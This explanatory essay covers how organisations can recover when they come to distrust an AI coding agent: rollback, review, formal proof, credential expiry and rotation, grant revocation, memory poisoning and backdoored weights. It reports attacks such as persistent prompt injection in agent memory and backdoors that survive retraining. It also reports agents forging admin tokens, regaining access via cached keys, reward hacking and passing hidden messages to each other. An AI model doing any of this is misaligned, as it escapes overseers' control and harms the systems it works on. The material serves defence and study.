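The PyPI case also exposes a weakness in rebuilds. If a machine's definition lists a package that nobody has published, anyone can claim the name, and every later rebuild will install what they upload. Pinning packages by fingerprint makes the build fail instead, because an unpublished package has no fingerprint to record. Some companies also wait before accepting new packages. A week's delay would have kept out the PyPI package, but not xz 5.6.0, which was public for nearly five weeks before Freund reported the backdoor.

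### Ninety days of an agent's work

Suppose a company has used a coding agent for 90 days, the agent wrote most of the new code, and the company now has reason to distrust the agent. Reverting to the version from before the deployment removes everything the agent committed but discards 90 days of work. Keeping the current version means trusting the agent's commits.

Debian's developers faced the same choice over xz. Joey Hess, a longtime Debian contributor, proposed returning to a version from before Jia Tan had direct access. Hess counted at least 750 contributions by Jia Tan and noted that Debian would have to reapply later security fixes. The original maintainer, Lasse Collin, instead removed the backdoor and kept most of the other work in a new release that May.

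Losing security fixes in a rollback is a bigger problem now that AI models find so many flaws. The blog post *AI thinks different* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A company that rolls back 90 days reopens every hole it has closed since, and attackers may know about some of them. Versions of outside packages from before agents worked on them may no longer be safe to use. Anthropic reports that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

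The company can make the choice easier by restoring an earlier version and then reapplying only the changes it has checked. How well this works depends on what the checks can detect.

#### Review

AI models can now review far more code than people can. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports a test on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 found 11 when it had only the source code, and 20 when the researchers also told it which rule the code was breaking. The newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 from the source code alone. The models may have found some of these bugs from memory, because recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed up to 2024. Mythos 5.2 found five of the nine bugs that no model recalled.

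The bugs in this test were accidental. Planted ones are probably harder to find, because an agent can choose a flaw that similar models tend to miss. The jump from 11 to 20 suggests that the company can help the reviewing model find more flaws by giving it written rules that critical code must obey, such as "nobody reads salary records without logging in".

Review can also cover the tools that the company's own code depends on. The researchers found previously unknown bugs in the compiler for the Rust language and in Caliptra, a hardware root of trust. The Caliptra flaw could have allowed the chip to run unverified firmware, so even the component that checks the rest of the machine needs review.

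People cannot keep up with the findings, however. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had collected 37,966 possible flaws found by its models, most of which had not yet had outside review. It and its partners had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 629. A planted flaw is easy to overlook in such a backlog, where it looks like one more mistake. A company can fix a flaw without knowing whether it was deliberate, but it needs to know that when deciding whether to keep the agent.

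#### Independent rewriting

Instead of inspecting the agent's code, the company can have another team or a different model rewrite it from the requirements, without seeing the original. A planted vulnerability then survives only if the second author introduces the same weakness.

Programmers who work separately make some of the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two AI models with similar training may share even more weaknesses.

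Rewriting is starting to take less human effort, at least for some formal work. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes how AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on the logic of programs into another formal language, with a machine-checked proof that each translation was faithful. The models completed 97% on their own. People spent about two days solving six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. But this method checks each translation against the original, so a faithful translation of flawed code would preserve the flaw. To remove a planted flaw, whoever rewrites the code has to start from requirements that the agent did not write, and these may not exist for features the agent designed itself.

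Testing the old program against the new one is not enough to find a backdoor. Two programs without backdoors can have different bytes, so Wheeler's exact comparison does not apply and the company can only compare how the programs behave. If a secret 64-bit number triggers the backdoor, trying every possibility at a million per second would take about 585,000 years (2⁶⁴ ÷ 10⁶ seconds).

#### Machine-checked proof

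A mathematical proof can cover all those inputs at once. In formal verification, someone states a property precisely and writes a proof that the program has it. A separate program then checks every step. The company has to trust the checker and the stated property, but not the author of the proof, so even a suspect agent could write the proof.

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how mathematicians checked a 17-million-line proof from an AI model with several independent programs, some in different programming languages. They worked from an inert export, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the original files.

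Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the approach to existing software. In a project with Theorem, Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for testing open-source software with automatically generated inputs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Claude turned existing tests into precise statements and proved that programs built from the libraries would not crash on any input of up to 64 MB, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It also found and repaired hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

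Because these proofs concern the compiled code, they also help against Thompson's attack. If an altered compiler added something that broke the proved property, the proof would fail, so the company doesn't have to trust the compiler to preserve that property.

РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the guarantees cover only the stated properties and assumptions, and so far only programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated Linux system. A proof that a program never crashes rules out many ways of breaking in, but it doesn't rule out a planted backdoor such as a login program that accepts a secret password, because that program can run without crashing.

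A fuller specification can exclude the secret password too. Google DeepMind's engineers proved that the compiled encryption library of Signal, a messaging app, matches a detailed specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. They spent most of their effort on the specification, not the proofs. This kind of proof would probably not catch code added elsewhere in the app to copy messages. There can also be errors in the runtime, the supporting software that a verified program needs to run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error in the runtime, found by testing a verified compression program.

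It makes sense for most companies to divide the 90 days of code by what an attacker could gain from a flaw in it. Code that handles logins, permissions, encryption and the build itself should get a proof or an independent rewrite. If the company can get neither, it should restore the old version of that code and reapply the security fixes by hand. Code that lays out a monthly report can stay after an ordinary review, as long as it runs without access to credentials or the network. The division is much easier if the company makes it before deploying the agent, labels every commit the agent makes, and has a person approve each change to the sensitive code.

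## Short-lived credentials and scheduled removal of privileges

A copied key still works after an operator rebuilds a server from clean code, because the rebuild doesn't cancel it. The third premise, that no credential or privilege from before the reset works afterward, therefore needs separate measures. Operators can issue ephemeral credentials, which expire after minutes or hours, and set end dates for permissions.

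### From signing key to token

In older systems, a program proves its identity with a password that an engineer once wrote into its settings. Anyone who copies the password can use it until someone changes it. Many newer systems use a token instead, a short piece of data that a program obtains when it needs access:

1. An issuing service holds a signing key, the secret with which it makes tokens.
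2. A program asks for access. The issuing service checks the program's identity and writes a token containing its name, its permissions and an expiry time.
3. The issuing service signs the token with the signing key, as a builder signs an image.
4. The program presents the token to a database, for example. The database checks the signature with a matching public key and checks that the expiry time has not passed.

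The database does not have to contact the issuing service, which makes the method fast. But the database accepts any token with a valid signature, no matter who made it.

In the second step, the program must prove its identity without a stored password, which a thief could steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this. In SPIRE, the software most closely associated with the standard, a helper program on each server first proves the server's identity to a central service, for example with a document that the cloud provider has signed for that machine. When a program requests a credential, the helper uses the operating system to identify the user account and container the request comes from. If these match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program gets its credential. By default, SPIRE's tokens last five minutes and its certificates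 last an hour, and the helper renews certificates before they expire.

Cloud providers run similar services. Amazon's lets a program take on a role, a named set of permissions, for 15 minutes to 12 hours.

If an agent copies a one-hour token on Monday, the copy will have expired by Friday's reset, even if nobody noticed the theft. Routinely replacing machines also helps even when nobody has detected a compromise.

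### Expiry, revocation and rotation

A credential can stop working in several ways, which demand different things of the operator.

| Measure | What happens | What the operator must know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The credential stops working at a time fixed in advance | Nothing | The thief finishes, or gets another credential, before that time |
| Revocation | The operator cancels the credential early | Which credential to cancel | Some services do not check for cancellations and still accept it |
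| Rotation | The operator issues a new credential and retires the old one | Every program that uses it | The old credential stays valid, or the thief obtains the new one |

Revoking a signed token is awkward because the database in the example checks only the token's signature and expiry time. The operator has to either send a list of cancelled tokens to every service that works this way or make tokens so short-lived that the list is hardly necessary.

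Short lifetimes also make the third premise simple to meet for tokens. The operator stops issuing them, waits until the longest-lived one has expired, and only then starts the new machines. This takes an hour with one-hour tokens, but it is no use against a password that is valid for two years.

### Five minutes from a search to a theft

An attacker who works fast can use a stolen credential before it expires, even if it is short-lived. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for application secrets, the passwords programs use to sign in to other services. The agents then signed in as those programs and went further into the victims' systems. In one case, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's cloud customers store passwords and keys, five minutes after starting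 its search. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was a single observed case, not an average.

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. The agent succeeded with the right version about 28 seconds later, without human help. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, sponsored the article.

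The article ties the theft to ARTEX, an open-source framework from July 2026 in which a person sets a goal and AI agents plan and carry out the break-in. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* reports instead that Microsoft attributed the theft only to agentic software in general. Microsoft does name ARTEX as the tool behind the wider searches for secrets.

The five minutes began with the search, and by then the secret may have been public for months, so it could have had a lifetime longer than five minutes and still been safe. If an agent searches at a random moment in the 90 days after a leak, a secret that lasts a year will still work, but one that lasts an hour has only about a 0.05% chance of working (one hour in 2,160). An agent that watches new code continuously would have better odds, but would still have to find the secret within the hour.

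Many secrets stay valid for years. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. Deleting a secret from the code does not help, because version control keeps the earlier copy. In GitGuardian's test on a simulated repository, an ARTEX agent found eight of nine planted credentials, including a key deleted one commit after it was added.

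Expiry helps much less when an agent takes a fresh token from a running program, or has a secret that can obtain one. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attack in which automated tools made more than 100 attempts to delete a cloud customer's storage accounts in about seven minutes, and most of the targeted accounts were lost. Microsoft's access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, but even a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough for these deletions.

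Speed makes attacks easier to notice. ARTEX does not hide its bursts of requests by default, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). An alarm that automatically cancels the credential might stop such an attack within minutes, but an alert that a person has to read first probably would not.

### Tokens that a hostile process can renew

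A program that runs for weeks needs a new token every hour or so, and in many systems it gets one by presenting a longer-lived secret. The application secrets that agents found on GitHub work this way, and so do refresh tokens, which an app receives and stores when a user signs in. If an operator cuts the lifetime of tokens to ten minutes but leaves a two-year secret in place, a thief with the secret can keep getting new tokens until it expires.

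SPIFFE and the cloud services identify a program by where and how it runs, so the program doesn't need a stored secret. But an agent that can run commands under the payroll program's user account may be able to obtain that program's tokens, and get a new one each time the old one expires. A short lifetime still limits how long a stolen token can be used elsewhere, but it does not shut out an agent that remains on the machine.

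Replacing the machine ends the renewals only if the issuing service also stops recognising the old one. Otherwise, the service will keep issuing tokens to the old machine if it is still running, or to any copy the agent has. The operator should therefore cancel the old machine's registration before starting its replacement.

The operator can also limit the total length of a session, so that the agent needs fresh approval after, for example, eight hours, however often its token renews. The operator can also tie each token to a private key held in the machine's hardware. Every request then needs proof that the sender has the key, so a copied token does not work on another machine. An agent can still misuse the token on the machine that holds the key.

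### Credentials an agent makes for itself

A ten-minute token can be enough to create a password that lasts two years, if its holder has permission to create credentials. The new password has its own expiry date and does not depend on the token.

In October 2026, attackers tried to sign in to the systems of ConnectWise's customers with stolen credentials. ConnectWise is an American company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. The attackers had broken into it and stolen credentials belonging to several apps of its backup service, which had wide access to customers' email, files and user directories in Microsoft 365. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, they made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes with four of these credentials.

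At one customer, a ConnectWise app gave itself the highest administrator role and then added new passwords to two other apps, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026). The new passwords were valid until 2028, and one of the two apps belonged to Huntress, the security firm that discovered the attack. ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential, but this could not cancel passwords on other companies' apps. ConnectWise warned that disabling its connections would not reverse earlier changes, according to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk*.

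Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group keeps its access to cloud systems by adding credentials to existing apps, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* (2026). It is less clear how much the AI agents decided for themselves. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds Huntress' own records consistent with Microsoft's account, but describes scripted tools that a human operator steered. The added credentials would have been just as useful to the attackers whether the AI agents or a human made the decisions.

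Infobae notes that Microsoft's guidance includes policies that limit how long an app's credentials may last. A 30-day limit would have ruled out a password valid until 2028, but an attacker with the highest administrator role can usually change the limit. An agent that sets up new services may legitimately need new credentials. It is safer for the agent to request them from a separate service that applies the limit and records who asked. The agent then doesn't need permission to create credentials directly or control over the limit.

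### A stolen signing key

An attacker who has the signing key can make tokens with any name, permissions and expiry time without using the issuing service, and every service that trusts the key will accept them.

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The group used the tokens to enter the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, describes the intrusion and links the group to China.

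Two safeguards should have made the key useless. Microsoft had meant it only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the company's checks let it also sign tokens for organisations' email. Microsoft should also have retired the key in 2021. It had been replacing these keys by hand but stopped after a replacement led to a major outage, and it had no automatic system to take over. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had set up on their mail logs. When the board reported, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

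Shorter token lifetimes would not have kept the group out, because it could forge a new token whenever one expired. New mail servers would not have helped either, because they would have accepted tokens signed with the same signing key. The forged tokens stopped working in late June 2023, when Microsoft made its services reject that key. Creating a new signing key does not stop forged tokens unless every service that checks tokens also rejects the old key.

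An operator can keep the signing key in a hardware module that signs tokens but never releases the key. An agent that gains access to the module can still use it to sign false tokens, but only until the operator cuts off that access. If the issuing service also records every token it makes, investigators can identify forged tokens by checking which ones are missing from the record. These precautions are worth taking against AI agents as well as human spies, since agents forged administrator tokens at OpenAI in July 2026.

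### Two rotations that left access behind

Replacing every credential an attacker may have copied is difficult. Cloudflare, which runs a large network that delivers and protects websites, had to do it in October 2023 after intruders broke into Okta, its supplier of login services. Cloudflare had thousands of exposed credentials to replace. It replaced most of them but missed one access token and three service accounts (accounts used by programs instead of people), which staff wrongly believed were unused.

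An intruder used stolen Okta credentials to get into Cloudflare's systems. The Record's *Nation-state actor used stolen Okta credentials in Thanksgiving attack, Cloudflare says* dates the first reconnaissance to 14 November 2023. Cloudflare noticed the intruder on 23 November, on a server that held internal documents and records of technical problems, according to *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas. By then the intruder had created an ordinary-looking user account, which would have kept working if Cloudflare had disabled only the stolen service account. Staff found the new account within an hour of disabling the service account. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials and reimaged every machine in its global network.

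At Aqua Security, the timing of the rotation was also a problem. The company maintains Trivy, a free program that many build pipelines use to scan software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged access token from the project, according to The Hacker News' *Trivy Security Scanner GitHub Actions Breached, 75 Tags Hijacked* (2026). Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) gives the sequence that followed:

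- On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones stayed valid.
- On 19 March, an attacker used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy add-on to code that stole credentials from its users' pipelines. The team contained the attack about three hours after it began.
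- On 22 March, the attacker had access again, published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

A script made the last of these changes in about two minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trivy Supply Chain Attack Expands With New Compromised Docker Images* (2026). Investigators believe the attacker used one service account's token, which gave access to several of the company's GitHub organisations.

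Itay Shakury, Aqua's vice president of open source, said that the rotation "wasn't atomic", according to The Hacker News, meaning that the team did not replace all the credentials at once. It took a few days, according to a statement in Briefly's *Aqua's Trivy Vulnerability Scanner Hit by Supply Chain Attack*. During those days, an attacker with an old token that still worked could have read the new credentials as the team stored them. Nobody has publicly established whether the attacker copied new credentials this way or used an old one that the team had missed.

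Aqua's commercial products were apparently unharmed. The company builds them on separate infrastructure that shares no secrets or signing systems with the open-source project, so the stolen credentials did not work there.

### A safe order for replacing credentials

The operator should replace a credential that can reveal or create others before the ones it controls. If the operator changes the database password first and saves it in a store that the agent can still open, the agent simply reads the new password. A safe sequence after a suspected compromise is:

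1. On a clean computer, list every credential that the agent could have read or created, including any that seem unused. Note which programs depend on each.
2. Suspend the agent, pause automatic jobs, and block the old accounts from the store of secrets and the build pipeline.
3. Replace the signing keys and make every service reject the old ones.
4. Replace the credentials of administrators, the issuing service and the store of secrets, and revoke the old ones.
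5. Disable every account, key and permission that someone created with the old credentials since the earliest likely date of the compromise.
6. Revoke the remaining passwords and keys, start the rebuilt machines, and give the new credentials only to them.
7. Try the old credentials to confirm that they fail, and set an alarm for any further attempt to use them.

The fifth step has to come before the sixth because an attacker could otherwise use a hidden administrator account to read the new credentials. The starting date for the fifth step also matters. Huntress advised ConnectWise's customers to check every app for credentials added since 13 October, two days before ConnectWise first noticed suspicious activity. It also told them to disable the ConnectWise apps rather than delete them. A disabled app cannot sign in, and investigators can still examine its settings.

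In routine rotation, the new credential usually starts working before the old one stops, so that programs can switch over without interruption. After a compromise, an attacker can use this overlap to copy the new credential. Without the overlap, some programs stop until staff update them, so staff may be tempted to leave a few old credentials in place. Short-lived credentials reduce this work because staff don't need to replace those that expire within the hour by hand.

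### Permissions with an end date

Replacing every credential can still leave an agent with too much access, because a new token carries whatever permissions the account has when the token is issued. If an agent's account has full control of the payroll database, the agent can get a new ten-minute token every ten minutes for years, each with full control. Engineers call such a permission a standing privilege because it stays in force until someone removes it.

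The automated deletions that Biometric Update describes relied on standing privileges. The stolen identity's roles let it manage and delete storage at any time, whether or not it had work to do. Separate locks on some resources blocked part of the attack, even though the roles permitted it.

Scheduled removal starts with requiring whoever grants a permission to set an end date, after which the permission lapses unless someone renews it. If a permission that is still needed lapses by mistake, work stops and people tend to report it, whereas a forgotten standing privilege can go unnoticed for years.

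A stricter version grants access per task. The payroll agent has no access to salary records until a job requires them. It then requests access to one table for one hour, and a person or an automatic rule approves the request. The permission ends when the job does, so a credential stolen between jobs gives the thief very little access.

Approval is the weak point because an agent that wants access can describe a job that seems to need it, and a person who sees 50 such requests a day may approve them all. Checking each request against a task assigned by someone other than the agent is safer. The agent could still misuse its access during a genuine task, and the deletion attack took only seven minutes.

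Periodic review catches permissions that the other rules have missed. *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys* (Smith, 2026) describes an inventory of several kinds of keys and tokens that GitHub introduced for its business customers. A company's own program can fetch the inventory regularly and pick out credentials that are unused, have broad permissions or never expire. Smith points out that the inventory does not enforce anything by itself. The company could add a rule that disables any credential nobody has used for 30 days. Such a rule would have disabled the four credentials at Cloudflare if they really had been unused. If they were in use, the records would have shown the staff that they were wrong to think otherwise.

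### Grants that outlast the permission behind them

An agent's permission can expire on schedule while the permissions it gave to others remain. Suppose a human administrator gives the company's payroll agent control of the payroll database for three hours on Monday morning so that it can repair a report.

| Time | Who grants it | Who receives it | Permission | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Human administrator | Payroll agent | Full control | 12:00 |
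| 09:40 | Payroll agent | Reporting program | Read salaries | None |
| 10:10 | Payroll agent | A new account, "export" | Full control | None |
| 10:15 | "Export" account | An outside application | Read salaries | None |

At noon the agent's permission expires, and a review of the agent's own account finds nothing wrong, but the other three permissions are still in force. If the agent knows the password to the export account, it can sign in there at 12:01 and have full control again. Deleting the export account would prevent this, but in many systems the outside application could still read salaries.

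The operator therefore has to treat the grants as a tree, with the human administrator at the root. The agent is a branch, the reporting program and the export account branch off from the agent, and the outside application is one step further out. If the operator has reason to distrust the agent, they should revoke every grant beyond it. They can then restore the reporting program's access under a human's name, because the program needs that access to work.

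Real grants can overlap or form loops. If a human had already given the reporting program the same access last year, that earlier grant should survive. The export account might also give full control back to the agent at 10:20, with no end date. A rule that keeps a permission as long as its grantor has the right to give it would then preserve both the agent's control and the export account's, since each supports the other.

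Griffiths and Wade (1976) addressed this problem for databases in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, on the principle that removing a grant should leave the system as if the grant had never happened. Their mechanism records who made each grant and when. A grant survives only if its maker already had the right to make it from another source that is still valid. In the payroll example, the agent gave the export account control at 10:10, when the agent's only right to do so came from the temporary 09:00 grant. The grant back to the agent at 10:20 came too late to support the 10:10 grant, so removing the 09:00 grant removes both. The reporting program keeps the access that a human gave it last year.

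Applying this rule strictly every time a permission expires would cause trouble, because an administrator who leaves a company may have set up hundreds of accounts that other people still need. For ordinary expiry, the operator can ask another person to take responsibility for each remaining grant by a deadline, and let unclaimed grants lapse. After a suspected compromise, it makes more sense to suspend the whole tree of grants at once, check them, and restore the legitimate ones.

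In some token designs, every derived token inherits the limits of the original. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes one such design. The service starts with a secret key K and computes a code from the token's contents, s₀ = HMAC(K, contents). Nobody can feasibly compute an HMAC code without the key, or recover the key from the code. To pass on a weaker token, the holder adds a restriction, such as "read only", computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, restriction), and hands over s₁ without s₀. The recipient can add further restrictions in the same way but cannot remove the existing one, because that would require s₀. If the original token expires at noon, every token derived from it expires by noon. The method does not cover a separate account that the agent creates with its own password, so the operator still has to control who can create accounts.

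A tree of grants also omits anything that an account read. If the agent used its three hours of control to copy a password from a settings table, the copy won't appear in the tree, and the password works for anyone who has it. The operator has to list the secrets that each account in the tree could have read and replace those as well.

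## Data, agent memory and model weights that survive a reset

A payroll server with a clean image and new credentials can't pay anyone until the operator reconnects it to the payroll records. For this reason, nearly every reset keeps some existing state, and the fourth premise is that nothing has been planted in it. Polinsky, Enck and colleagues (2019), in *n-m-Variant Systems*, explain how the premise can fail for web servers that restart regularly from a clean image but keep their records in a separate database. An attacker who takes over one server can write an attack into the database, and that attack can then take over each fresh server that reads it.

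### What operators keep

| Carried-over state | Why operators keep it | How it can hold a plant | What cleaning takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | They hold the organisation's records | A row that gives an account extra rights, or a small program stored inside the database | Recreating the structure from trusted definitions, then checking the records |
| File stores | Staff need the documents | A file that attacks the program that opens it | Converting files to simple formats that cannot contain programs |
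| Caches | Fetching everything again is slow | An altered copy of a trusted item | Deleting the cache and refilling it from the source |
| Logs | Investigators and auditors need them | Text that an agent later reads as an instruction | Keeping them as evidence and showing agents only selected fields |
| Agent notes and instruction files | Agents need them to continue long tasks | An instruction that looks like a fact or a preference | Deleting them, or rebuilding them from entries of known origin |
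| Model weights | Training is too expensive to repeat | A hidden behaviour, or a way in that the model learned | Retraining, editing the weights, or using another model |

Caches are the easiest to deal with, because the only downside of deleting one is lost time. They are also easy to overlook. OpenAI found that agents had regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left in a cache.

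A foothold in a database can be ordinary data rather than a program. If a payroll application looks up its administrators in a table, one extra row in that table works as a hidden administrator account. A malware scanner would not flag the row, so someone has to compare the table with a list kept elsewhere, such as the personnel department's record of who should have access.

### Stored text that an agent obeys

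Most programs keep instructions separate from data, but a language model receives both as text and can mistake a sentence in a document for a request from its user. Security researchers call attacks that exploit this indirect prompt injection. Without memory, the effect usually ends with the session. But many agents now save notes, and a memory system adds the relevant ones to the model's context in later sessions. An instruction hidden in those notes comes back with them, even on a new machine.

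Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested each stage of such an attack on six models. They hid text in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. In 200 attempts, the false memory was meant to change an agent's later actions, such as where it sent files. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 91.5% of these attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%.

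The researchers then placed false memories among genuine ones and started new sessions without the original document. When the new task was related to a false memory, the memory system retrieved that memory 94–98% of the time. Once it was in the context, the agents acted on it in 60–89% of cases. On unrelated tasks, both rates were below 20%, so a false memory can go unnoticed until a related task comes up.

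Sonnet rarely saved the false memories, but it still acted on 60% of those it received in related tasks. An employed agent may be able to write to a shared memory directly, without tricking another model into saving anything, which would bypass the stage at which Sonnet resisted best.

Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026), in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, ran a similar attack on two widely used agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, with three Chinese models. On average, Claude Code saved the malicious instruction in 66.9% of trials and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In new sessions, the stored instruction made Claude Code leak private information in 81.7% of trials and OpenClaw in 55.5%. When Claude Code ran on Qwen3-Max, it leaked information in only 6.4% of trials during the session in which it read the document, but in 70% of trials in later sessions, although that rate varied widely. An operator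 who watched only the first session could easily conclude that the attack had failed and keep the agent's memory.

An instruction file is an even better place than agent memory to plant a foothold. Many coding agents load a file of project rules at the start of every session, so a foothold there does not depend on the memory system retrieving it. The malware of May 2026 that Matsuoka describes hid in start-up settings of this kind. Because these files are short and seldom change, the operator can treat them as code, requiring a person to approve each change and preventing the agent from writing to the approved copy.

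### Why deleting the first entry is not enough

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, followed a single malicious instruction through five memory systems. They gave agents sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, added the instruction once to something the agent read during the first task, and let the work continue. The share of later tasks in which the agent obeyed is the product of two rates, how often the memory returned the instruction and how often the agent then acted on it. For two of the systems, with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, the results were:

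- A-MEM: 89.8% × 23.4% ≈ 21.0%
- Graphiti: 33.4% × 23.2% ≈ 7.8%

Both systems had stored the instruction in over 98% of runs. The difference arose later, because A-MEM searches whole notes from past sessions, while Graphiti returns short facts that often omit the instruction. With wording refined for each system, the agents obeyed the instruction in 44% of later tasks with A-MEM and 9% with Graphiti.

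The instruction also spread to new memory entries, even though the test setup left retrieved memories out of each new record to prevent recopying. When an agent obeyed the instruction, it produced a record of having done so, which the memory system saved. With the refined wording, about 63% of the tasks in which A-MEM returned the instruction involved at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original entry would not have protected those tasks. The operator has to check everything that agents wrote in any session where the bad entry was in the context.

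A large store of harmless notes weakens the attack but doesn't reliably stop it. After about 50 earlier conversations, agents using a system called Letta never obeyed the instruction in a later task. Agents using another system, Memora, obeyed it in only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of runs. Obeying once may be enough if the instruction is to create an account or send out a key.

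### Defences for agent memory

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save anything that a document asks it to save. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated process to improve the wording of such a warning. In tests targeting the assistant's opinions and manner, the improved warning cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false memories from 95% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack could adapt to the warning. Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved none in either case, so the protection a warning gives can vary greatly between models.

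Huang, Zhang and Jia found that their warning often reduced new writes to memory but gave little protection once the malicious instruction was there. An operator who adds a warning after a reset but keeps the old notes is therefore mostly protecting against new malicious instructions, and any already in the notes can still affect the agent.

Filters that inspect each entry before saving it become much less effective when the harm comes from several entries in combination, or from one that only a later situation activates, according to *MemPoison* (2026). *PerMIT* (2026) also argues that checks within a single exchange are insufficient, and proposes machine-checked guarantees for the memory as a whole. Such a guarantee could prove that only approved writers had changed the memory, but not that they were honest, so it would not rule out harmful entries written by an agent the organization employs.

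In these experiments, outsiders mislead honest agents. An untrusted agent can write a harmful note in its own words, leaving no suspicious document for a scanner to find. The operator can restrict what agents save and how much of it later agents see, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving and retrieving freely also helps agents with long tasks.

### What a model learned in training

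A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input. An agent normally can't change its own weights while it works, so a foothold in them comes from an earlier stage. The model's supplier may have put it there, the training data may have contained it, or the training may have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Replacing a machine does not remove the foothold, because the operator loads the same weights onto the new one.

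OpenAI reviewed the training behind the July 2026 incident and found that one agent had been rewarded for copying a software library it was supposed to recreate without seeing the original. The agent had found a flaw that let it reach the hidden original. During one of the training runs, agents increasingly probed the surrounding systems in this way. After OpenAI rebuilt a server that agents had misused to exchange messages, agents running on a model trained during the misuse found a new way to leave messages there. The model may have learned the idea in training, though a capable model could also have worked it out on its own.

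An operator can change a password that a model has memorised, but a general tendency to look for ways around restrictions is harder to remove, and it works on systems the model has not encountered before. OpenAI stopped all use of the model and of others derived from it, and moved the weights to restricted storage.

A backdoor is a more specific kind of plant, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into models and then tried to train them away. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), some of the backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and one kind of training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

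Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, asked whether a company would accidentally remove a backdoor by adapting a model to its own work. They gave three coding models a backdoor that made the models send out a file of secrets. They trained the models first on examples of good work, then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. They also tested backdoors that an attacker had prepared to withstand this training.

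| Model size (parameters) | Backdoor works before retraining | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 inputs containing the trigger, so a change of one point is a single case. Training on examples removed most of the ordinary backdoors' effect, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. None of the retrained models sent out the file when given 100 inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. These models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose rates may differ. Still, the results give good reason not to count routine retraining as a reset.

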